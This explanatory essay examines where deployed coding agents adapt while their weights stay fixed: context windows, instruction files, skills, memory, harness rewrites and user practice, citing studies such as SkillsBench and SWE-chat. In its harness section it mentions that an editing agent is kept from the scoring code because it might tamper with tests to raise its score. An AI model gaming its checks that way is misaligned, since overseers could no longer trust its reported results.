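# Is the AI system the model or the ecosystem? Where deployed AI learns and how its gains accumulate

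## What is a deployed AI system made of, and what would it mean for it to adapt?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces more. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release these models in numbered versions, and a version normally stays the same until a newer one replaces it. Even so, people often get better results from a version over time, as users find better ways of asking and programmers improve the software around the model. The company also uses some of what happened in practice to train the next version. Something therefore adapts through use, but people disagree about whether it is the model, the product built on it, or a larger arrangement that includes the users and the company. Coding agents, which write and run software at a user's request, are the best place to study this because their work leaves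 the fullest record.

### The model

Strictly speaking, the model is only the trained neural network. A neural network consists of many connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start out random. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input.

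Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word across a huge body of text, and training adjusts the weights slightly after each error. The network picks up factual knowledge as a by-product, which Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls "parametric memory" because it is stored in the weights, or parameters. A pretrained model can continue a document but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. The score can come from people. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes a version in which people rank two or more example texts and training pushes the model towards outputs like the ones they preferred. For programming, the score can come from an automatic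 check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

After release, the weights stop changing. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on them, as Transformer points out. One reason is that training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another is that if every user's feedback changed the weights, hostile users could train the model to behave badly. The weights therefore improve only when the developer releases a new version, typically every few months, though Cursor, which makes a code editor, has cut the interval to hours for one of its own models. Successive versions from one developer form a model lineage if each is trained partly using what the earlier ones produced or revealed.

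### What surrounds the model

A model can only turn text into text. To edit a file or run a program, it needs a harness, the software that builds the model's input, runs tools for it and decides when to call it again. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* calls this software a "scaffold". A coding agent is a model working in a harness over many steps. Anthropic describes its own product in these terms: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The names of commercial products tend to blur this distinction.

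Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how OpenAI's harness, Codex, goes about a job:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any project instructions, a note of the current folder and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model produces either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and what to do with it (run this shell command, for instance).
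4. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing to the model again.

One request can set off hundreds of these rounds, and Codex resends the conversation in each one. This is the most important detail for adaptation, because the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Its apparent memory within a conversation is text that the harness stores and resends.

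Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (word fragments, which average about 3.5 English characters for Claude). The window has to hold the output as well as the input. When a long conversation approaches the limit, the harness replaces the full text with a shorter summary, which can lose details. Anthropic warns that instructions a user gave only in conversation may not survive this compaction. A new session starts without the old conversation in the window.

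To get around this, the harness can load an instruction file, a text file that carries lessons over between sessions. One common format, AGENTS.md, appears in more than 60,000 open-source projects and typically holds setup commands, test commands and style rules. Claude Code has an equivalent, CLAUDE.md, and can read AGENTS.md in its place. It also keeps notes that the model writes after a user corrects it, which Anthropic calls auto memory, and the harness reloads them in later sessions.

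The contents of these files are added to the context window as text that the model may or may not follow, so they do not bind it the way a setting binds ordinary software. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because longer files take up more of the window and the model follows them less reliably.

The parts are partly interchangeable. According to Bolin, Codex can call any model behind a compatible interface, so different models can run in the same harness. But Codex also comes with separate instructions for particular models, so changing the model changes part of the prompt too. Anyone trying to work out which part produced an improvement has to account for this.

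### What counts as adaptation

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a Python repository (a project's code and its history). The agent edits a file and runs `pytest`, the usual command for Python tests. The edit is fine, but dozens of tests fail because they need a database that the project's own command, `make test`, starts first. The developer types "use make test here", the agent does so, and the tests pass. The agent uses the right command for the rest of the afternoon. The next morning, the developer opens a new session, and the agent runs `pytest` again.

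Adaptation here means a lasting change in behaviour that is caused by experience in use and improves later performance. The afternoon's change was caused by experience and it helped, but it did not last, because it was a response to text in the context window and disappeared when that text did.

The condition about experience excludes many of the ways AI gets better. If a developer releases a stronger model after a bigger pretraining run, users gain, but not because of anything they did. The condition about improvement matters because a lasting change can easily make the system worse. If the user had written `make test` into an instruction file and a colleague later renamed the command, the file would cause the error in every session until somebody noticed.

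This is close to what other fields mean by learning. *Learning in Plants* lists principles common to psychologists' definitions, including that learning requires some experience and that the change must last. The requirement that the change be an improvement comes from the study of machines. In *Why Should Machines Learn?*, Simon (1983) defined learning as adaptive change in a system that lets it do tasks of the same kind "more efficiently and more effectively the next time", as worded in the National University of Singapore's *CS 3243* lecture slides (2004).

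Simon's definition depends on knowing what the system is, which is disputed for coding agents. There is also disagreement about what counts as learning. *Learning*, which compares definitions across several traditions, finds that some define it as a change in behaviour and others as a change in internal structure. If learning is a change in behaviour, an agent that runs `make test` next week has learned, wherever the reminder was stored. A structural definition requires us to find what changed and decide whether it is part of the learner. *Transformer* takes a strict structural view, in which learning is the updating of weights. It compares a chatbot's stored notes to the tattoos of the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on what he has written down. "Adaptation" is the more convenient word because it doesn't specify where the change occurs.

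Continual learning is, roughly, learning that goes on during deployment and persists without destroying earlier abilities. Most researchers who use the term have weights in mind, but *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* uses it more loosely, for lasting updates in any of five components: the weights, the context window, stores of memory, the harness and the tools. On that account, files like CLAUDE.md are already an early form of continual learning, and so, in a weaker sense, is what a model picks up within a very long context. Persistence does come in degrees, since a user can reopen a saved session days later and find an earlier correction still there. Even so, the most natural place to draw the line is the end of the session, so that a change counts as lasting if a fresh session would show it.

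### Five places to keep the lesson

The correction about `make test` could end up in any of these:

- The session. The sentence stays in the conversation and the harness keeps sending it. This one user benefits, until the session ends or compaction drops the sentence.
- An instruction file. Somebody adds a line about `make test` to the project's AGENTS.md. Anthropic suggests doing this when the model makes the same mistake a second time, or when a user retypes a correction from the last session. Everyone who runs an agent that reads the file on this repository benefits, for as long as the line stays there and stays true.
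- The user's head. Next time the user names the test command in the first message, or checks which command the agent ran before believing a wall of failures. The user benefits in other projects and with other companies' agents, for as long as the habit lasts.
- The harness. After enough complaints, the toolmaker changes the software so that it looks for a project's own test command at the start. Everyone who installs the update benefits, until some later release undoes it.
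- The next version's weights. The developer trains the next model partly on records of sessions like this one, or on practice tasks that resemble them. Everyone who uses the new version benefits, in whatever harness, for as long as that version stays in service.

The instruction-file entry covers several kinds of file, and a file's location determines who it applies to. Claude Code loads personal files that apply to one user's projects, project files that a team shares along with its code, and policy files that a company can install on every machine. Auto memory is stored in the user's home folder, so lessons saved there don't reach colleagues.

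Toolmakers do work in the way the harness entry describes, though it may look like the least likely of the five. Some of Codex's methods for managing context and avoiding repeated computation came from bugs that users reported, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

The lesson also becomes more general as it moves to the harness or the weights. The need to run `make test` is a fact about this repository, so there would be little point in building it into weights that serve everyone. Doing so might not work either. Goedecke, an engineer, writes that fine-tuning a model on a single repository (training it further on that code) was an obvious idea in 2023 but has largely come to nothing. The harness or the weights could usefully include the general habit of finding out how a project runs its tests before running them.

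*Prosaic Continual Learning* relies a good deal on a similar distinction, between having the right information for a job and becoming more capable in general. Notes can supply the information, and a new model version can even inherit the notes its predecessor wrote. On this account, general capability improves only when the next version comes out.

### Model, product or ecosystem

The unit of adaptation is the smallest thing that contains both the experience and the lasting change it causes. There are three main candidates.

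The first answer is that the system is the model. On this view, the weights hold the ability, and everything else is part of the model's environment. The line in AGENTS.md helps the model do its work, but the model has learned nothing, and the system will not have adapted until the developer trains a new version.

The second is the product: the model, its harness and the files that the harness loads. Hardly anyone uses bare weights. *From Models to Systems*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning engineering, starts from the observation that a model is almost always one component of a larger system, and its authors show that the two can come apart in quality. At the hotel site Booking.com, more accurate models of what travellers wanted did not reliably raise sales, and sometimes lowered them. If the product is what adapts, then the new line in the file counts as adaptation and so does the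 harness update, while the user's better habits remain the user's own. (The file is an awkward case. It belongs to the project's owners, and it affects the agent only because the harness loads it.)

The third candidate is the ecosystem, which adds the users, the files and writing they share, and the developer who retrains the model. The argument for including all of these is that the lesson can spread among them. The user knew it first, colleagues may read it in a shared file, and a later model may learn it through the retraining loop, in which records or results of use help train the next version. The same textbook chapter describes similar loops in older systems, where people respond to a model's predictions and their responses become its later training data. Examining the model alone would not reveal such a loop. If the ecosystem is what adapts, every place on the list counts except the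 session.

The choice of unit affects what one should expect from a model with fixed weights. Suppose the agent in the example completes more of a team's tasks in October than in June, on the same model version. If the unit is the model, its ability has not changed, people have become better at using it, and a test of the model from June still describes it. If the unit is the product, the June result is out of date as soon as the harness or the files have changed. If the unit is the ecosystem, even a new test of the product in October could miss part of the gain, because some of it is in how the team now divides its work and words its requests.

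The distinction also affects who gets the credit. The developer trained the model, the toolmaker may have fixed the harness, and a team member wrote the line about `make test` in AGENTS.md. Attributing the whole October improvement to the model credits the developer with the work of the other two. If the team later moves to a competitor's agent, it keeps the line in AGENTS.md but loses the fix in the old harness.

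## What can be learned while the weights stay fixed?

A coding agent can still learn while its weights stay fixed, through changes to the text the model reads or to the software around it. Conversations, instruction files, skills and stored memories all work through text. Tools can work either way, since each has a written description for the model and a program that runs. Text is easier to write and correct than code, but the model may not act on it, whereas code runs every time.

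There is some theory on why text might substitute for retraining. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) treat adaptation as a function that turns a context $c$ into parameters $\theta(c)$, which the system uses to make its prediction $f(x;\theta(c))$. They prove that under narrow conditions (squared-error loss, a linear output layer and fixed features), adjusting the parameters explicitly for each context is equivalent to letting the context steer the computation. Language models don't meet those conditions, so experiments are needed to find out how far the equivalence carries over to them.

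### The context window and its compression

Within a session, nobody has to decide to save a lesson, and no search step can miss it, because the harness resends the conversation with every call. But the context window has limited room. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working in growing contexts, describes several remedies. A harness can prune old material by fixed rules, or show the model how much room remains after each tool call. It can also let the model write code that calls several tools and returns only the final result, which keeps the intermediate output out of the window.

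Pruning and summarising both lose material, sometimes including important material. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. The agent used an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites the agent's accumulated notes in full at each step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. The paper calls this context collapse. Compaction does much the same thing to a conversation, so it presumably carries a similar risk, though a single case doesn't show how often collapse happens.

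The paper's own method, ACE, avoids full rewrites by keeping the notes as a list of short entries, called a "playbook". Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. After the agent attempts a task, one model call looks for lessons in the record of the attempt, and another drafts new or amended entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, and a clean-up step removes entries that mean nearly the same as another. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played every role, so the notes could not bring in knowledge from a stronger model.

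In the main experiment, ACE built a playbook from a set of training tasks and the agent then used it on new ones. Zhang and colleagues ran this with and without giving ACE the correct answers to the training tasks (scores in %):

| Benchmark | No playbook | Built with correct answers | Built without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps) | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| Formula (financial calculations) | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
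| FiNER (labelling items in financial filings) | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |

On AppWorld, ACE did about as well without the correct answers, because it could learn from whether the agent's code ran or failed. Labelling a filing gives no such signal, and almost all of the gain on FiNER disappeared without the answers. When ACE updated its playbook during the FiNER test, again without answers, accuracy dropped to 67.3%, lower than the model scored with no playbook.

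So these notes are only as reliable as the feedback they're based on. Coding agents get better feedback than most agents because they can run tests, but test results can mislead too. In the `make test` example, dozens of tests failed because a database wasn't running. An automatic note-taker could easily have saved the lesson that the edit was wrong.

### Instruction files

A person can write AGENTS.md line by line, or the agent can draft the whole file with a built-in command. The harness loads the file in every session, so retrieval is automatic. But a line can be false, outdated, or redundant because the agent would have found the same information by looking around.

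Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran the largest of the experiments described here. They mainly measured whether an agent's code change passed tests the agent had not seen. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established collection of real software issues, and built a second set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written their own context files. They tested four pairings of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

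Files that the agents generated for themselves lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, but neither change was statistically significant. They also raised the cost per task by 20% and 23%, respectively. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which wasn't significant either (p = 0.21), although they did significantly better than the generated files.

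The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a Python package tool, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests and read more code, which accounts for much of the added cost. Overviews of the repository didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that people should leave out generated files for now and write down only what the project's other documentation doesn't cover.

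In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) asked why the effect is so small. He took 17 tasks from three Python repositories and ran all of them on Codex and 15 on Claude Code under three conditions: no context, the full AGENTS.md in every prompt, and a set of wiki pages that the agent could open as needed. Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs respectively, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. These differences are well within the noise, and the null result is weak evidence on its own because, by Khatri's estimate, a study this small would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. His analysis of the near misses, where an agent failed by only a few tests, is more useful. In one, the agent built the required optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it retried after a login token expired instead of refreshing the token beforehand, as the task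 required. Nothing a developer would plausibly have put in AGENTS.md would have prevented either failure.

One of Khatri's repositories, a compiler called opshin, comes close to the `make test` case. Its AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in the prompt, Claude Code launched the full suite an average of 2.44 times per run, down from 3.67 without it, and the average run time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. Khatri found this pattern after the fact, on five tasks, and it didn't appear with Codex, so he treats it as exploratory. Still, it is the sort of benefit one would expect, in which the agent solves the same problems but wastes less time.

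Studies disagree on whether the files raise or lower costs. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that they cut mean completion time from 163 to 130 seconds and mean output by about 20%, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that costs rose by a similar proportion. Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because they used different agents, each with its own set of borderline tasks, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex and its costs rose too. A simpler possibility is that the effect depends on the instructions in the file, since a warning about a slow test suite saves time and a request for thorough testing adds it.

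None of these studies measured whether the code followed the project's conventions, which is a large part of why people write instruction files. A file could make code follow those conventions more closely without changing the pass rate.

### Skills

A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and optionally scripts, templates or worked examples. It covers a type of job, such as processing a certain kind of scientific signal, whereas AGENTS.md covers a project. The harness normally shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model opens the full file if the job seems to call for it. This saves room in the context window, but the model may never open a file it needs.

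Skills have done much better in tests than instruction files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 87 tasks in eight fields, each with an automatic pass/fail check, and ran them with and without skills that people had written independently of the benchmark. Reviewers rejected skills that gave away a task's solution. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

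That average probably overstates what a skill would add to a task picked at random, because the reviewers also rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The gain also varied by field, from 28.8 points in natural science to 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the models' training already covers each field. This would help explain the disappointing results for AGENTS.md. A coding agent's training already covers how Python projects usually work, and the agent can inspect the project it is working on, so a file has less to add.

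More text isn't always better. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that on an earlier edition of the benchmark, two or three skill modules raised scores by 18.6 points, while four or more raised them by 5.9. Crowding may explain the smaller gain, but tasks that come with many modules may simply be harder.

In the result most relevant to adaptation, Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills before attempting each task. All three did worse than with no skills at all, by 8.1 points for Claude Code, 11.3 for Codex and 11.5 for Gemini CLI. The run records showed that agents never opened some of the skills they had written, spent time writing that should have gone into the task, and wrote confident instructions that were wrong.

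These agents wrote their skills before they had any experience of the task, which is a poor test of learning from use. *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026) describes a method that revises a skill repeatedly. It reports a pass rate of 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skill and 42.9% for skills the agent wrote for itself. Without its self-improvement stage the method scored 55.9%, so revision seems to help a good deal. But the skills it produces are specific to a task, and the pass rate doesn't show how much they would help with a different one.

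### Memory that has to be looked up

An agent can also keep notes outside the context window and fetch them when needed. The harness gives the model tools to create, read, update and delete memory files. In a later session, the agent can search these files by keyword or by similarity of meaning, or follow a pointer from a file that is always loaded. The store can be far larger than the window, but someone or something has to realise that a relevant note exists. For example, an agent about to run `pytest` has no particular reason to search its memory for advice on it.

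In SkillsBench, finding the right skill was usually not the main obstacle when humans had written the skills, and many of the remaining failures came after the agent had opened the right file. Finding the right skill was a real problem when models had written the skills themselves. This suggests that labelling a note so that an agent will recognise its relevance in a later session is a separate ability, which models did not have reliably in these tests. A bigger store doesn't make up for poor labelling. In two of Khatri's three repositories, the wiki held roughly 10 and 18 times as many words as AGENTS.md, but the pass rate didn't rise.

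Outdated notes are also a problem because the agent will retrieve them as readily as current ones. ACE's counters are one defence because, unlike an ordinary text file, they track how often an entry has misled the agent.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* offers a rough calculation of how far notes could go. It imagines a model with a context window of one million tokens, half of which it reserves for the current task. The other half holds short notes that are always loaded, while detailed documentation stays on disk. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes and the model does ten tasks a day, the room lasts

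$$\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 10} = 50 \text{ days.}$$

Around then the developer releases a new version, which takes over the notes, compresses them and continues, perhaps with a larger context window. The essay describes its numbers as invented and close to a worst case. A model that added 1,000 tokens a day and kept the rest in documentation would have room for 500 days.

The rate of note-taking determines when the window first fills up, but whether the scheme can continue after that depends on compression. Suppose a new version arrives every 50 days and halves the notes it inherits. The second period starts with 250,000 tokens of notes, so the room runs out after 25 days unless the window has grown. If it has, the notes peak at 750,000 tokens in the second period and 875,000 in the third, then level off just below a million, so a window of 1.5 million tokens would be enough indefinitely.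 But after five such halvings, a note of 1,000 tokens is down to about 31. That is enough for "use `make test`" but too short to explain why a payment system has four special cases. Some notes will go out of date and can be deleted, which makes the job easier. Still, the scheme depends on models repeatedly shortening their own notes without losing what matters, and that is the step at which Dynamic Cheatsheet went from 18,282 tokens to 122.

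The calculation also assumes that a model can make good use of half a million tokens of notes. Anthropic's advice to keep each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines suggests that current practice falls far short of this. Cost looks like less of an obstacle, because a provider can store its processing of text that recurs in every call and charge less for that text. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACE on GPT-5.1, this caching covered 91.8% of the input and cut the input bill by 82.6%. Finally, the scheme assumes that what the model needs to learn can be written down as notes. People who think deep new concepts require changes to the weights would disagree.

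### Tools, and the Kiro case

Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, provides a well-documented example of a toolmaker learning from use without retraining anything. Joe Hsu, Shweta Garg and Murali Krishna Ramanathan explain the process in Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)*, a blog post from February 2026:

1. Every day the system samples thousands of real sessions from users who have given permission. (Enterprise users are opted out by default.)
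2. A language model goes through everything the agent did in each session, including sessions that ended well, and looks for the cause of any wasted effort.
3. It draws a general lesson and compares it with those already in a knowledge base, checking that the lesson is new, specific enough to act on and consistent with the rest. Confidence in a lesson grows as more sessions show the same pattern, and the system revises or removes lessons that turn out to cause problems.
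4. The team turns high-confidence lessons into changes to a prompt, a tool description or the agent's behaviour, reviews them and ships them.

One problem this turned up was in file search. To find Python files, the agent would search for `*.py`. In ripgrep, a search program common in the code models learn from, that pattern also covers subfolders. Kiro's search tool needs `**/*.py` for the same result, but its description didn't mention this. The tool returned nothing and reported no error, so the agent assumed the files didn't exist. It then read through folders by hand or tried other searches, which took about five extra turns each time. Ordinary pass/fail measures had missed the problem because the agent often completed the task anyway.

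Adding one line to the tool's description cut the share of searches with the wrong pattern from 26.10% to 0.30%, and the share of affected sessions from about 23% to under 0.3%.

These are the company's own before-and-after figures, with no control group, but a drop that large in the specific error the line addressed is hard to attribute to anything else. Kiro doesn't report how many more tasks succeeded or how much time users saved. Since agents usually recovered from the failed search, the gain in finished work must be much smaller than the fall in errors.

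The same post describes an error that persisted even though the tool's description covered it. Agents kept writing commands such as `cd src && npm test`, which move to a folder and then run something there. Kiro's tool rejects `cd` and has a separate setting, `cwd`, for choosing the folder. The model still fell back on the familiar form in about 4% of shell commands, and 18% of sessions ran into the resulting failure. The team then changed the harness code to convert the command into the form the tool accepts and add a reminder for the model. The team projects that this will remove nearly all of the failures, but the post reports no measured result.

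In the search case, the model lacked a fact, and a sentence supplied it. With `cd`, the model had the fact but still sometimes followed a strong habit from training. Code can deal with that because it works even when the model follows the habit.

### Harness code that other agents rewrite

Kiro's team still reviews each fix. Several research projects go further by having a coding agent rewrite the harness while the model stays fixed. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), one agent works on a small batch of tasks, and a second reads the records of its successes and failures, names a suspected cause, considers alternatives and writes a patch to the harness. The second agent cannot see the scoring code, because it might then tamper with the test to raise the score. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) adds a prediction of each edit's effect and tests that prediction in the next round of runs.

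The harness edits that survive tend to be mundane. *Self-Harness* (2026) lists examples such as creating the required output file early, making environment changes persist between shell commands, and redirecting the agent after a long run of unproductive tool calls. The edits differ from model to model because they compensate for a particular model's failures. A lesson in harness code may therefore lose its value when the developer replaces the model, even if the code remains. *Harness-R1* (2026) is a partial exception to keeping weights fixed, since it trains the weights of the model that edits the harness but not those of the working agent.

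Some of the improvement may not carry over to new tasks, because a harness can become tuned to the tasks used to develop it. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which searches for harness changes that save tokens, cites work by Wang and colleagues that found limited gains on tasks held back from the search. *SoL-Pi*'s own results on held-out tasks were more encouraging.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, examined whether a better harness lets a model solve new problems or makes it more reliable on those it could already solve sometimes. They used an optimiser called Meta-Harness and ran each task many times. The average success rate on a single attempt indicates how reliable the model is, while the share of tasks solved at least once in, say, 64 attempts indicates how many it can solve at all.

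On LawBench, where the model must predict the criminal charges in a case, the optimised harness raised the single-attempt success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, by 25.1 points. When the model had 64 attempts at each task, the share of tasks it solved at least once rose by only 3 points. It solved 53 of the 100 tasks with the original harness, and 49 of those plus 7 others with the optimised one. Most of the improvement came from succeeding more often on tasks the model could already solve in some attempts.

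A harness can extend what a model can do by changing what information the model gets. Questions in HotpotQA require combining facts from several articles, and one concerned the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness used its second search to repeat the question, and in 128 runs it never found the article on George Litto that the answer depended on. The optimised harness used its second search to look up the name it had just found. It found the article in 125 of 128 runs and gave the right answer in 122.

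Gains like this were less common on the hardest questions. On the hard part of HotpotQA, the original harness solved 70.7% of questions at least once in 128 attempts, and the two optimised ones solved between 70.7% and 73.2%. On hard AppWorld tasks, where the agent acts and sees the results, the share solved rose more, from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%.

For someone who asks an agent to do a job once, reliability is most of what matters, and a 25-point gain is large even if the model can't do anything new. But the gain may not carry over to other datasets. When Kim and colleagues tried their text-classification harness on three datasets it had not been tuned on, it improved single-attempt accuracy slightly on two, and over 64 attempts it solved fewer problems than the original harness on all three.

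## What do users learn, and how does it spread?

Users search for better methods by hand, much as harness optimisers do automatically. A developer tries a different wording, splits a job into smaller steps or asks for a plan before any code, then keeps whatever seems to work and tells colleagues. These experiments are easy to run, but users rarely do the same task both with and without the new method, so most of what they learn is based on impressions.

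Impressions are good enough when the effect is large. If `make test` works where `pytest` produced dozens of failures, nobody needs a second trial. Smaller effects are another matter. Suppose that asking for a plan first raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 70%, which would be a very useful trick. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a user would need about

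$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.7-0.6)^2} \approx 350$$

tasks with the plan and another 350 without it. One would therefore expect users to be right about the blunt facts of their tools and to hold a mixture of sound and mistaken beliefs about everything finer.

### Do people get better with practice?

In its *Learning curves* report of March 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared long-standing users of Claude with newer ones. It drew on a sample of about a million conversations from 5 to 12 February, and counted as long-standing anyone who had signed up at least six months earlier. The comparison amounts to estimating $\beta$ in

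$$\text{success}_i = \alpha + \beta \, \text{veteran}_i + \gamma_{\text{task}(i)} + \delta^{\top} x_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $\text{veteran}_i$ is 1 if a long-standing user held conversation $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ absorbs differences between tasks, and $x_i$ holds the other controls. With no controls, veterans succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. Within the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap was about 3 points. Adding the model, the type of use and the country brought it to about 4. (The report's summary speaks of a 10% higher success rate, which must be a relative figure.)

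Practice would explain this, but Anthropic discusses two other possible explanations. People who signed up early may be more technical and have work that better suits the tool. People who got poor results may also have left, so that the long-time users still in the sample are the ones for whom Claude worked.

Such departures could produce the whole four-point gap. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 55%, for an average of 65%, and nobody improves. If 57% of the weaker half give up within six months, the remaining users average 69%. These numbers are invented, but a 20-point spread between users and a dropout rate of that size wouldn't be surprising.

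The controls for task and country address the simplest cohort explanation, that veterans bring easier jobs, but not the possibility that veterans understand their jobs better. Sign-up date is also a loose measure of practice, since someone who registered a year ago and didn't return until last week counts as a veteran.

Anthropic measured success by having Claude read each conversation and judge whether it had gone well. The company has an interest in the result, but the more practical worry is that Claude could overrate conversations with experienced users. Someone who states a goal clearly and confirms when Claude has met it leaves a transcript that looks successful, regardless of how useful the result was outside the chat.

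Anthropic did not repeat the comparison in a later edition of the same index, from mid-2026, and used time since sign-up only as a control variable, so the February figures remain a single cross-section. Outsiders could in principle check them, because Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three external institutions designed and ran their own studies on Claude usage data.

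Following the same people over time removes much of the problem, because a rise in one person's output can't come from differences between early and late adopters or from people leaving. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, tracked the company's own staff and found that an employee's output rose as he or she adopted new AI tools. But the tools were improving during the same months, and adopting a new tool is different from getting better at an old one, so the result doesn't show how much practice contributed.

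### What experienced users do differently

Whatever the reason for their success, veterans use Claude differently than newer users. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, they were 8.7 percentage points less likely to just give Claude an instruction, and were more likely to go back and forth with it. They also used it more for work.

People supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let the agent act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, and the share grows with experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often. Anthropic's figures, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, show that users with around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns,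 while more experienced users do so in about 9%. They seem to stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work as it happens, stepping in when it goes wrong.

A user has to recognise a mistake to interrupt at the right moment, and recognising it may depend more on knowing the subject than on knowing the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner. Claude then looked for evidence of success, such as passing tests or committed code. Novices reached this "verified success" in 15% of sessions, and users of intermediate expertise or above in 28–33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for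 experts. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

These differences are much larger than the gap between veterans and newcomers, and they remain when comparing sessions with the same kind of work, month and estimated task value. They are partly circular, because Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and a session in which the user keeps being wrong is also less likely to succeed. Even so, the study offers a plausible alternative explanation for the tenure result. If early adopters tend to know more about the work they bring, some of the four points could come from what they knew before using Claude. That part would not count as adaptation, because use did not cause it.

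Using AI can also make it harder to acquire such knowledge. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* describes a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers learned a new Python library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about the concepts they had just used, and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished only marginally faster. By contrast, 68% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users said they learn more with AI. Both could be true, since the survey respondents chose what to use AI for and may have been thinking of tasks they would never otherwise have attempted, but only the trial tested knowledge directly.

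### What real coding sessions record

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool called Entire and agreed to publish the results. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Unusually, it matches each session to the repository's history line by line, so researchers can see what became of the agent's code.

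Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit (a saved change to the project). Users left out most of the rest, about 30% of everything the agents wrote. Deleted code may still have given users ideas, but the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the commit contained nothing similar.

Users also pushed back in 45.7% of turns in Claude Code sessions, by supplying a correction, rejecting the work or reporting that it failed. The share was 50.2% with interruptions included. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. In one session, a user complained that a list appeared too slowly on screen. The agent kept adjusting the delay between individual items even after the user pointed out that the slow part was the animation of the whole container.

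The pushback figure is less precise than it looks, because a small language model labelled the turns and agreed with human annotators 79% of the time on a simple yes-or-no judgement. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Sessions in which the user threw everything away leave no commit, so the data excludes them, which probably makes the agents look better than they are.

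The surviving share rose fifteen points from 44.3% in the dataset's first release, in April 2026, but this rise doesn't show that users learned. Between the releases, the number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Different people were using different agents, many of them newer, and any of these changes could have raised the share even if no one had learned anything.

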